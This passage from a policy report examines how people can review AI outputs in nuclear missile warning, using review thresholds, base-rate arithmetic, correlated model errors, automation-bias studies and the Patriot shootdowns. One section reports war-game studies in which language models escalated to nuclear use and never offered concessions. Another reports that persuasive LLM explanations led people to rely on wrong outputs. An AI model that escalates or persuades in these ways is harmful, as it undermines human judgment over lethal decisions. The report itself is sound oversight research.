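| Maintenance forecast | It would take a warning sensor or command link out of service, or it contradicts an inspection | An engineer with the original readings | One day |
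| Message routing | No acknowledgement arrives, or all the chosen routes share one relay | The communications duty officer | None before sending; 30 seconds to choose another route |
| Intrusion alert | Any alert on a computer that handles warnings or orders | The cyber duty officer, who tells the warning commander at once | One minute to mark data as suspect |
| Track classification | Every track that the model labels as a threatening missile, and any other track on which sensors conflict | An analyst with the raw sensor data | 90 seconds |
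| Threat ranking | Every ranking that goes to a conference | A second officer who can see the full, unranked list | 30 seconds |
| Strike options | Every new or altered option | A planner and a lawyer with the source intelligence | Hours |

Track classification and threat ranking together take two minutes, which leaves one minute for the team to report. Some reviews will overrun, so the rule for each task has to cover what happens when time runs out. A missile warning should go forward with the label "not reviewed", because holding it back would use up the president's time. A new strike option should wait until it has been reviewed. The president would still have the preplanned options that lawyers have approved, so waiting would do much less harm than acting on a mistaken estimate of civilian deaths.

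Message routing is the only task here with a human on the loop, because an approval step could delay a launch order or an order to stop. Sending the message by several routes at once is better protection than an approval step. A missing acknowledgement gives the officer something concrete to act on.

When there is an intrusion alert, software can automatically mark data as suspect, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a warning computer. If disconnection were automatic, an intruder could take part of the network offline by setting off an alarm.

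### Individual triggers or whole categories?

The table lists some outputs that a human must review every time and others that need review only when something looks wrong. Reviewing every output in a category is simpler and harder to evade, and it doesn't rely on a program to detect its own mistakes. An auditor can compare the number of missile tracks with the number of reviews, and any difference is a violation.

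Reviewing only the cases that trigger an alarm saves people's time, but it adds another automated decision, because a program selects which cases the analyst sees. If that program fails, the analyst sees nothing unusual. An enemy who learned its rules could also design an attack that avoids setting off the alarm. Anyone who relies on such alarms has to test them as carefully as the model they are supposed to check.

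Even so, having people review every output would be impractical. In 1979, NORAD's routine conferences already far outnumbered those about possible threats. A modern network produces far more data, and people who approve thousands of correct outputs are likely to stop reading them closely.

Mandatory review makes the most sense for outputs that are both rare and close to a launch decision, such as new strike options and tracks labelled as threatening missiles. For other outputs, triggers are a reasonable compromise if analysts also review a random sample of the outputs that set off no trigger. Suppose a filter discards 100,000 detections in a month and analysts check 1,000 of them at random. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. Almost 300 detections could still have been wrongly discarded, so sampling can check the filter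 over many months but cannot show that any particular detection was rightly discarded.

Someone will also want to suspend a mandatory review during a crisis, when alerts multiply and each one seems more urgent. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 requires a decision by the deputy defense secretary, which is workable for a weapons programme but not for a four-minute alert. If the review had a time limit, a warning could go through with a "not reviewed" label when time ran out, and nobody would have to suspend the rule. The system would also log each missed review, so auditors could later see how often the warning centre had gone without one.

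## Where should the threshold for review be set?

A trigger such as low confidence or sensor disagreement needs a value at which it fires. To choose one, officials can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. A review is worthwhile when

probability of error × loss the reviewer would avert > cost of the review

A reviewer averts a loss only by catching the error in time, so the average loss averted per error is the full loss multiplied by the chance of a timely catch. The cost of review includes delay as well as the reviewer's time. Suppose a missed generator failure costs $200,000, and an engineer who charges $500 to recheck a forecast catches half the misses. The engineer averts $100,000 per error on average, so a recheck is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.5 percent.

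C. K. Chow derived a version of this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's program can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the result, the program should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the program should reject every case in which it is less than 95 percent confident. Mistaking a missile for a research rocket might be 1,000 times as bad as a rejection, in which case the program should apply the label "research rocket" only when it is at least 99.9 percent confident.

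This works only if the program's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff, and a separate threshold for each label does better. The costs are often unknown too. For that case, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes capping the share of cases that the program may reject and minimising errors within that limit. A cap suits an office with a fixed number of analysts, but a warning centre would reach it during a crisis.

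Chow's rule also does not account for how good the reviewer is. Since about 2018, researchers working on "learning to defer" have trained programs to predict which cases a person would handle better. Most of these programs learn from old cases with known answers and from records of what experts decided (*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, 2026), but nobody has such records for nuclear attacks.

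### When a mistake could start a war

The formula is much less helpful when the loss is enormous. Suppose a mistaken retaliation would do $100 trillion of damage, and a reviewer still costs $500 and catches half the errors. The threshold falls to a one in 100 billion chance of error. No practical test could show that a program's chance of error is that low, so every output would go to a reviewer.

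An engineer could try to calculate the probability instead of measuring it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why this doesn't help much. Suppose the engineer calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the engineer's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the engineer's figure, and it depends almost entirely on the two guesses about the argument.

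Delay can also cause an enormous loss. At a debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI in warning because every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a balance between false alerts and missed ones, given the lead time that response plans need. On Blair's timeline, a 90-second review starting at minute 4 would leave more than 11 minutes before the president's deadline, but one starting at minute 16 would overrun it.

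Because the losses on both sides are huge, officials need to know roughly how they compare, but not the size of each. Hellman, who has tried to quantify the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, argues that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. Such estimates are probably useful here too, if officials also have a reasonable idea of how often an alarm is false.

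### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. These numbers are invented, and the system would be far better than the one NORAD had in 1980. The table shows what would happen over 100 million days.

| | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms |
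|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that every sensor detects | 100 × 0.99 = 99 | 100 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 | 98 |
| Days on which every sensor gives a false alarm | 100 million ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 | 100 million ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 | 100 million ÷ 100,000 = 1,000, plus about 1 by coincidence |
| Chance that the alarm is real | 99 ÷ 10,099 = 1% | 98 ÷ 99 = 99% | 98 ÷ 1,099 = 9% |

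When a single sensor raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. Overlooking this is called base-rate neglect. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives a similar example from the search for alien radio signals, in which an algorithm that is right 99.9 percent of the time still produces about 100 false detections for each real one. Operators eventually notice that most alarms are false. Cazares, in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, writes that American threat detectors that do well in tests can raise so many false alarms in use that operators ignore them or turn them off.

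If a second, independent sensor also gives an alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99 percent, because the two almost never give a false alarm on the same day. This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology. But some false alarms may come from a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that processes their data. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms do, a shared false alarm occurs on one day in 100,000, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9 percent. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 49 percent. A third sensor exposed to the same fault would hardly change either figure.

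Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can therefore produce a common-cause failure without sharing any code, since they may all mishandle the same difficult inputs.

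The fraction of false alarms that the sensors share can decide whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose leaders will respond to a double alarm unless a review exposes it as false. The review would catch nine in ten false alarms, but if the attack is real, it has a 10 percent chance of making the response too late. With independent sensors, the review has a 0.9 percent chance of preventing a mistaken response and a 9.9 percent chance of delaying a justified one too long. It is worthwhile only if a mistaken response would be at least 11 times as bad as a late one. If the sensors share a tenth of their false alarms, those chances become 82 percent and 0.9 percent, and the review is worthwhile unless a late response would be more than about 90 times as bad as a mistaken one.

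A country whose submarines would survive a first strike has less to lose from a late response. Officers can also reduce the harm from delay by passing the alarm on while the analyst is still examining it.

The chance of an attack also changes with events. If a crisis raised it to one in 1,000 per day, an alarm from a single sensor would imply a 91 percent chance of attack. The sensor would be no more accurate, and the one-in-1,000 figure would be a guess. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 study of inadvertent nuclear war describes a procedure in which one tactical sensor would be enough for high confidence during a crisis. The arithmetic partly supports such a rule, but the rule would drop the second sensor when leaders were most likely to believe a false alarm. It would be safer to keep requiring a second source and have officers seek it more urgently in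 a crisis.

### Two AI tools with the same training data

When two AI tools at a warning centre agree, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one tool's result if both were trained on the same simulated attacks, even if they came from different companies. For example, if the simulator modelled the exhaust plume of a research rocket wrongly, both tools could label a real research rocket as a missile.

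Different language models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also highly correlated. It suggests overlapping training data as one of several possible causes.

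Adding models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and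 the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

These experiments used text, and some of the models are now old, so the numbers don't transfer to missile tracks. A buyer can measure the overlap directly by running both tools on the same cases. If each is wrong on 100 of 10,000 cases, independent tools should share about one error. Ten shared errors would match the one-tenth figure in the table. The test cases have to be real, because if they come from the simulator used to train both tools, the simulator's mistakes will count as correct answers.

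Shared inputs are as dangerous as shared training. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together when they receive the same faulty evidence, such as telemetry. Two tools that read a fused picture like Pathfinder's could fail together in this way.

### How many alarms can analysts review?

However officials set the threshold, the centre needs enough people to do the reviews:

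alarms per hour × minutes per review ≤ 60 × number of analysts

Two analysts who need six minutes per review can handle at most 20 alarms an hour. If a lower threshold sends them 40, they have three minutes for each. For example, if the software makes ten errors a week, a high threshold might send eight of them to the analysts, who would have time to catch 90 percent, or about seven. A low threshold would send all ten, but the analysts would be hurried and might catch only 60 percent, or six, so more errors would get through even though the lower threshold looks more cautious.

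A heavy load can also reduce the evidence that a reviewer sees. AHRQ, an American health research agency, describes hospital staff who each watch the heart monitors of up to 40 patients. The screens typically show only one electrical trace per patient so that all the patients fit, whereas a standard diagnostic test uses 12. In a warning centre, the equivalent would be replacing raw sensor frames with a coloured label.

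The staffing formula gives only the upper limit, because alarms arrive at uneven intervals. In the simplest standard queueing model, with one analyst and six-minute reviews, an alarm waits an average of six minutes if the analyst is busy half the time and 54 minutes if the analyst is busy 90 percent of the time. A centre that has to judge a missile track within three minutes therefore needs analysts who are idle for much of their shift, which is hard to justify in a budget.

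*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold that accounts for the queue of questions awaiting review. In its model, an AI should pass a question to an expert when its chance of being right is below 1 − M/E, where E is the penalty for a wrong answer and M is the total penalty for one more review, including the extra wait it causes for later questions. If E is 10 and M is 1, the AI passes a question to an expert when its chance of being right is below 90 percent. If a backlog raises M to 4, the threshold drops to 60 percent. When experts were slow, this approach did better on medical exam questions than one that ignored the queue.

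Sending fewer outputs for review as the backlog grows would suit maintenance forecasts but is dangerous for missile warning. In a crisis, the backlog would grow and the software would stop referring doubtful tracks to analysts. An enemy could cause this with decoys. A warning centre should therefore reserve some analysts for threatening tracks and let the backlog reduce review only of less urgent outputs.

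Reviewers' fatigue matters as well as the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that accounts for changes in people's performance as their workload accumulates, and sets upper and lower limits on that workload. A lower limit makes sense in a warning centre if analysts who rarely review anything get out of practice.

### Errors that set off no alarm

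When a filter discards a real signal, it raises no alarm and the error doesn't show in its record. Lowering the alarm threshold further along the chain will not recover the signal. Saketos and colleagues describe a similar problem in their system, which gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If early results make one type of answer look more reliable than it is, the system stops sending that type for review and the mistake goes undetected. They address this by assuming that a type is unreliable until enough reviews suggest otherwise. For a new filter, this would mean checking many of its discards at first and fewer later.

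Random audits can then estimate how often the filter is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

To be 95 percent confident that a filter wrongly discards fewer than one signal in 10,000, auditors need to check about 30,000 samples without finding an error. This follows from the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. At one minute per sample, the check takes one analyst about three months of full-time work. If auditors find one error, they need about 47,000 samples in total for the same confidence.

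The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half, 30,000 clean samples support a limit of only one in 5,000. The count should restart after a major change to the filter.

Random samples also consist mostly of ordinary events such as fires and sunlit clouds, so auditors can learn little from them about how the filter handles missiles. Auditors should add samples from cases the filter almost kept, and weight the results so that these cases do not distort the overall rate. They can also feed the filter recordings of real launches, on equipment not connected to the live displays.

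The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. If a sensor has gone 3,000 days without a false alarm, the rule gives an upper limit of one false alarm per 1,000 days. If the true rate is one per 10,000 days, an officer who uses the upper limit will put the chance that an alarm is real at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and will be more likely to dismiss a real attack.

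### Calibrating the model

Any threshold on a confidence score depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of outputs that are correct. Auditors can check calibration by grouping past outputs by score and counting the mistakes in each group. A few hundred cases are enough to show that outputs scored at 0.9 are right only 70 percent of the time, but checking a score of 0.9999 takes tens of thousands of cases.

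A model that is well calibrated in training can also be badly wrong in service. Suppose half the tracks in its training data are attacks, and it gives a new track a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one track in 10,000 is an attack in the real world, the correct odds are about 10,000 times lower, and the chance of an attack is about 1 percent. Engineers can build this correction into the model, but it depends on how common attacks are, which nobody knows.

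Poor calibration could also stay hidden until a crisis. At the debate with Mineiro, Paul Scharre, who had led a Pentagon group on autonomous weapons policy, worried about a model that performed well in peacetime, so that operators came to trust it, and then failed in a crisis unlike anything it had encountered. Years of good scores on routine launches would not rule out such a failure.

Simulated attacks can fill only part of the gap. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) concludes that a model must be tested on real data to find out whether simulated data help it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two comparisons in which image models trained on synthetic pictures did worse than models trained on real ones. Simulation is still useful for finding faults, because engineers can investigate why a model missed a simulated attack,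 but a model that detects them all may have learned a quirk of the simulator.

Officials can set a numerical threshold for outputs that routine launches can test, such as a prediction of where a rocket will land, and adjust it as results come in. But routine launches cannot test a model's judgement that a launch is the start of a nuclear attack, so a person should review every threatening track, whatever the model's confidence score.

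## How well do people catch a machine's errors in the time available?

Sending every threatening track to a person helps only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. No published experiment seems to have tested officers at a missile-warning console, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistake a warning team might make than to how often it would make them.

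Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. Staff in a warning centre could report an attack that isn't happening because the machine falsely labelled an object as a missile. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, so staff could miss a real attack. People can also trust a machine too little and reject a correct output, such as a warning of a real attack, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

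### Following bad advice and missing silent failures

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. All had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

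Experience did not protect airline pilots from the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 of them in a simulator, and the pilots missed about half of the failures that the automation did not report (*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, 1998). Some shut down an engine because of a false fire message. About two thirds of those pilots later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there, so an investigator with only their testimony would have concluded that they had checked.

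*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study with a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The chance of a change after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure deference rather than error.

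Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 percent and 18 percent after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

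This is good news for military training, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment also could not show that West Point's teaching caused the difference. Some cadets had made the same mistake before they saw the advice and so had nothing to change, which means the 8 percent figure does not imply that cadets caught the other 92 percent of errors. The experiment did not test omission, since every participant saw every aircraft.

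Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more common. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct first judgement because of wrong advice about 7 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 11 percent in earlier medical studies. When they had to hurry, this happened no more often, but they relied on the AI more and their wrong answers were further from the truth. The AI still improved their accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying.

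High stakes do not necessarily make people more sceptical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, though the difference was only a trend and the study needs repeating. The evidence on reliability is stronger. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make this error more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. This supports Paul Scharre's worry that years of good performance in peacetime would leave operators too trusting in a crisis.

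### Rejecting good advice

In the West Point study, cadets apparently rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so they seem to have counted nearly all of them, including those in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

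*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a clearer case of under-trust. Participants in the experiment knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Those who worried about how they looked to others followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. An analyst who works beside colleagues and whose every decision is recorded might also want to look independent.

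Too little trust in a machine has killed people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The right amount of trust is harder to determine in a missile-warning centre. Most alarms are false, so an officer who doubts them is usually right. Training officers simply to trust the software more, or less, would replace one kind of error with another, so they need to know which outputs to doubt.

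### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot is a highly automated air-defence system that could fire with very little human involvement. In an account by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later worked on keeping Patriot operators vigilant, the American think tank CNAS attributes the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

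The Tornado was returning to its base when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The air-defence crew believed it was coming for them and fired in self-defence. Several faults combined, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

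The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the way the Army used the system, calling the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noting that operators had learned to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. Such a protocol makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The crews had the authority to overrule the machine but lacked both the training and the information to know when they should.

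Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the tradeoff behind this design. A person is there to stop the system from hitting the wrong aircraft, but also slows it down and makes it less likely to hit an incoming missile. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die. A nuclear warning team is in a better position because it can report low confidence immediately and revise the rating as more data arrive.

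### What do language models do in war games?

Patriot's software labeled an aircraft, whereas a language model in a planning cell would write the options. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what these models recommend by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. In each game, one model played all eight rival countries for 14 turns, and each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. All five showed some escalation, often suddenly. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 percent of actions for the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without that training.

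Far more nuclear weapons went off in the 21 games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser step into full-scale war the other two times. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when losing.

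The rules partly explain this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore a good strategy for winning. There were no human players, so it is unclear whether people would have done the same.

Payne's finding about deadlines is more relevant to missile warning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. Even so, a buyer who tested a model only on planning questions with no time limit could be badly misled about what it would recommend in a crisis.

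Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use itself in under 2 percent. These results are more consistent with Payne's 95 percent than they appear, because his games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it, and rules that reward escalation could account for the rest.

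The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of that gap may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

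Neither study compared the models with people, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did. In that study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a US-China crisis near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour. Telling the models to simulate players who were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how an adversary's leaders will react. However, the game had no nuclear options, and all three models are old.

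A simulated leader can reveal that a model is sensitive to deadlines or gives different advice each time, but not how often a decision-support tool would lead to war, because an officer reads the tool's suggestions and can reject them. A reviewer would probably notice a draft that proposed a nuclear strike over a border skirmish, but omissions are much harder to notice. If a tool ignored concessions as consistently as Payne's models did, the officer would see a list of plausible options and be prone to an error of omission.

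Planners can guard against missing options by requiring every draft to include certain kinds, such as waiting, negotiating and lowering the alert level. They can also run the same request several times and give the reviewer all the versions. Differences between the versions can point to an error, though a model can make the same mistake in all of them. Researchers could measure how well reviewers catch errors by giving real planners the same crisis with and without the tool, planting errors in its drafts and counting how many the planners find.

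### Which remedies fit into a few minutes?

The most direct remedy is to have the analyst judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

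*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. On speed and accuracy alone, a warning centre should therefore show the machine's label straight away.

When an analyst at a warning centre has already seen the software's label, "missile, 0.91", her agreement with it adds little. The commander gets something closer to a second opinion if the analyst reaches the same view from the satellite frames alone, so it is worth giving her 20 or 30 seconds of a 90-second review to study them before she sees the label. In the meantime, the label can go to the commander marked "not reviewed".

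Reviewers need to see the raw evidence to catch a machine's errors, but seeing it is not enough. Officers used direct sensor feeds to expose the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The students in Skitka's study also had correct evidence in front of them, but most of the time they followed the computer anyway. The procedure has to make people use the evidence, for example by requiring the analyst to enter what each sensor shows before giving a rating.

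Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews made automation bias errors as often as people working alone. Two people at one console see the same prompt, and each may assume that the other has checked it. A second reviewer would probably be more useful in another room, with data from a different sensor, giving a rating before the two talk. They can work at the same time, so this requires more staff but adds little time.

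Training takes no time during an alarm. In the same experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Trainers can also plant errors so that trainees experience a failure. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

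Airport security plants errors in live work by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. Doing this in a nuclear warning centre would risk another false alarm like that of November 1979, so instructors should plant errors only on separate simulators. Trainees will know that it is an exercise, so they will probably perform better than they would on a quiet night shift. The planted errors should include missing tracks as well as false ones, because ordinary warnings about automation bias failed to reduce errors of omission.

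Explanations are the least promising of these remedies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read an explanation relied more on the AI, largely in cases where it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down considerably. An analyst with 90 seconds should not spend any of them reading a paragraph of explanation from the software. A short list of which sensors have detected the object, and which are not covering the area, would be faster to read and easier to check.

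### Will faster software leave more time to think?

The case for AI in nuclear warning is largely that software can do the sorting and leave people more time for judgement. Critics reply that faster software will make human review a formality, because an officer with ten seconds to look at a finished recommendation can do little except approve it.

Experiments only partly support the critics. The pathologists relied more on AI when they had to hurry, but Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies found that people relied less on automation under time pressure. Whether reviewers catch errors in time depends largely on how hard the output is to check. They may need only ten seconds to see that a radar isn't pointing at an object, but more than an hour to verify a language model's summary of 200 intelligence reports.

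Experience with conventional targeting is more worrying. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces find and select targets. Twenty people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period. The military seems to have used much of the time it saved to attack more targets with fewer staff, which does not leave more human attention for each target.

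A missile warning differs because there is one apparent attack to assess, so time saved can't go into assessing hundreds more. If better software characterised a threat a minute sooner, the warning team could spend the extra minute checking it, but the team's commander might prefer to report a minute earlier. In later budgets, the Pentagon might also decide that such a fast system needs fewer analysts. The promise that AI will free time for judgement is therefore credible only if the written procedure reserves that time, for example by guaranteeing the analyst 90 seconds with the raw data however quickly the software finishes.

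### Losing the skill to check

People who rarely do a task themselves may lose the ability to notice when a machine does it badly. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop appeared within months, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of it.

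The risk is probably greater for people who never acquired the skill. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Missile-warning analysts gain experience mainly from routine launches, tests and false detections, which are the cases software is most likely to take over. The first officers to use a new model would know how to work without it, but those who joined ten years later might not, even though they would have to take over if the model failed or the data fell outside the conditions in its certificate.

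Analysts who judge the sensor data before seeing the model's label would stay in practice and review more independently. A centre could also hide the label from each analyst for some entire shifts, while a supervisor watches the model's output in case the analyst misses something. Each year, the centre could compare analysts' unaided ratings with the known outcomes of routine launches to detect any decline in skill before a crisis.

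## Who can check secret systems from outside?

If analysts lost their skill or a filter discarded too much, the evidence would be in classified records held by the command at fault. The public can't check those records, though in the United States a few outsiders with security clearances can, at least in principle. Foreign governments have only their own intelligence and each other's statements, and an experiment with British politicians suggests that a nuclear-armed state might gain by making misleading statements.

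### American outsiders with clearances

| Body | What it can examine | Who receives its findings | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records and staff, including secret programmes | The defense secretary and Congress | The secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, but must give Congress reasons |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agencies' records, through cleared staff | Congress, and the public if the report is unclassified | It can only recommend changes |
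| Pentagon's operational test office | Realistic tests of major systems | The defense secretary and Congress | The latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds |
| Congressional defence committees | Classified reports, briefings and hearings | Members and cleared staff | They depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them |
| Independent commissions | Whatever their charters allow | Usually Congress or the defense secretary | They disband after reporting |

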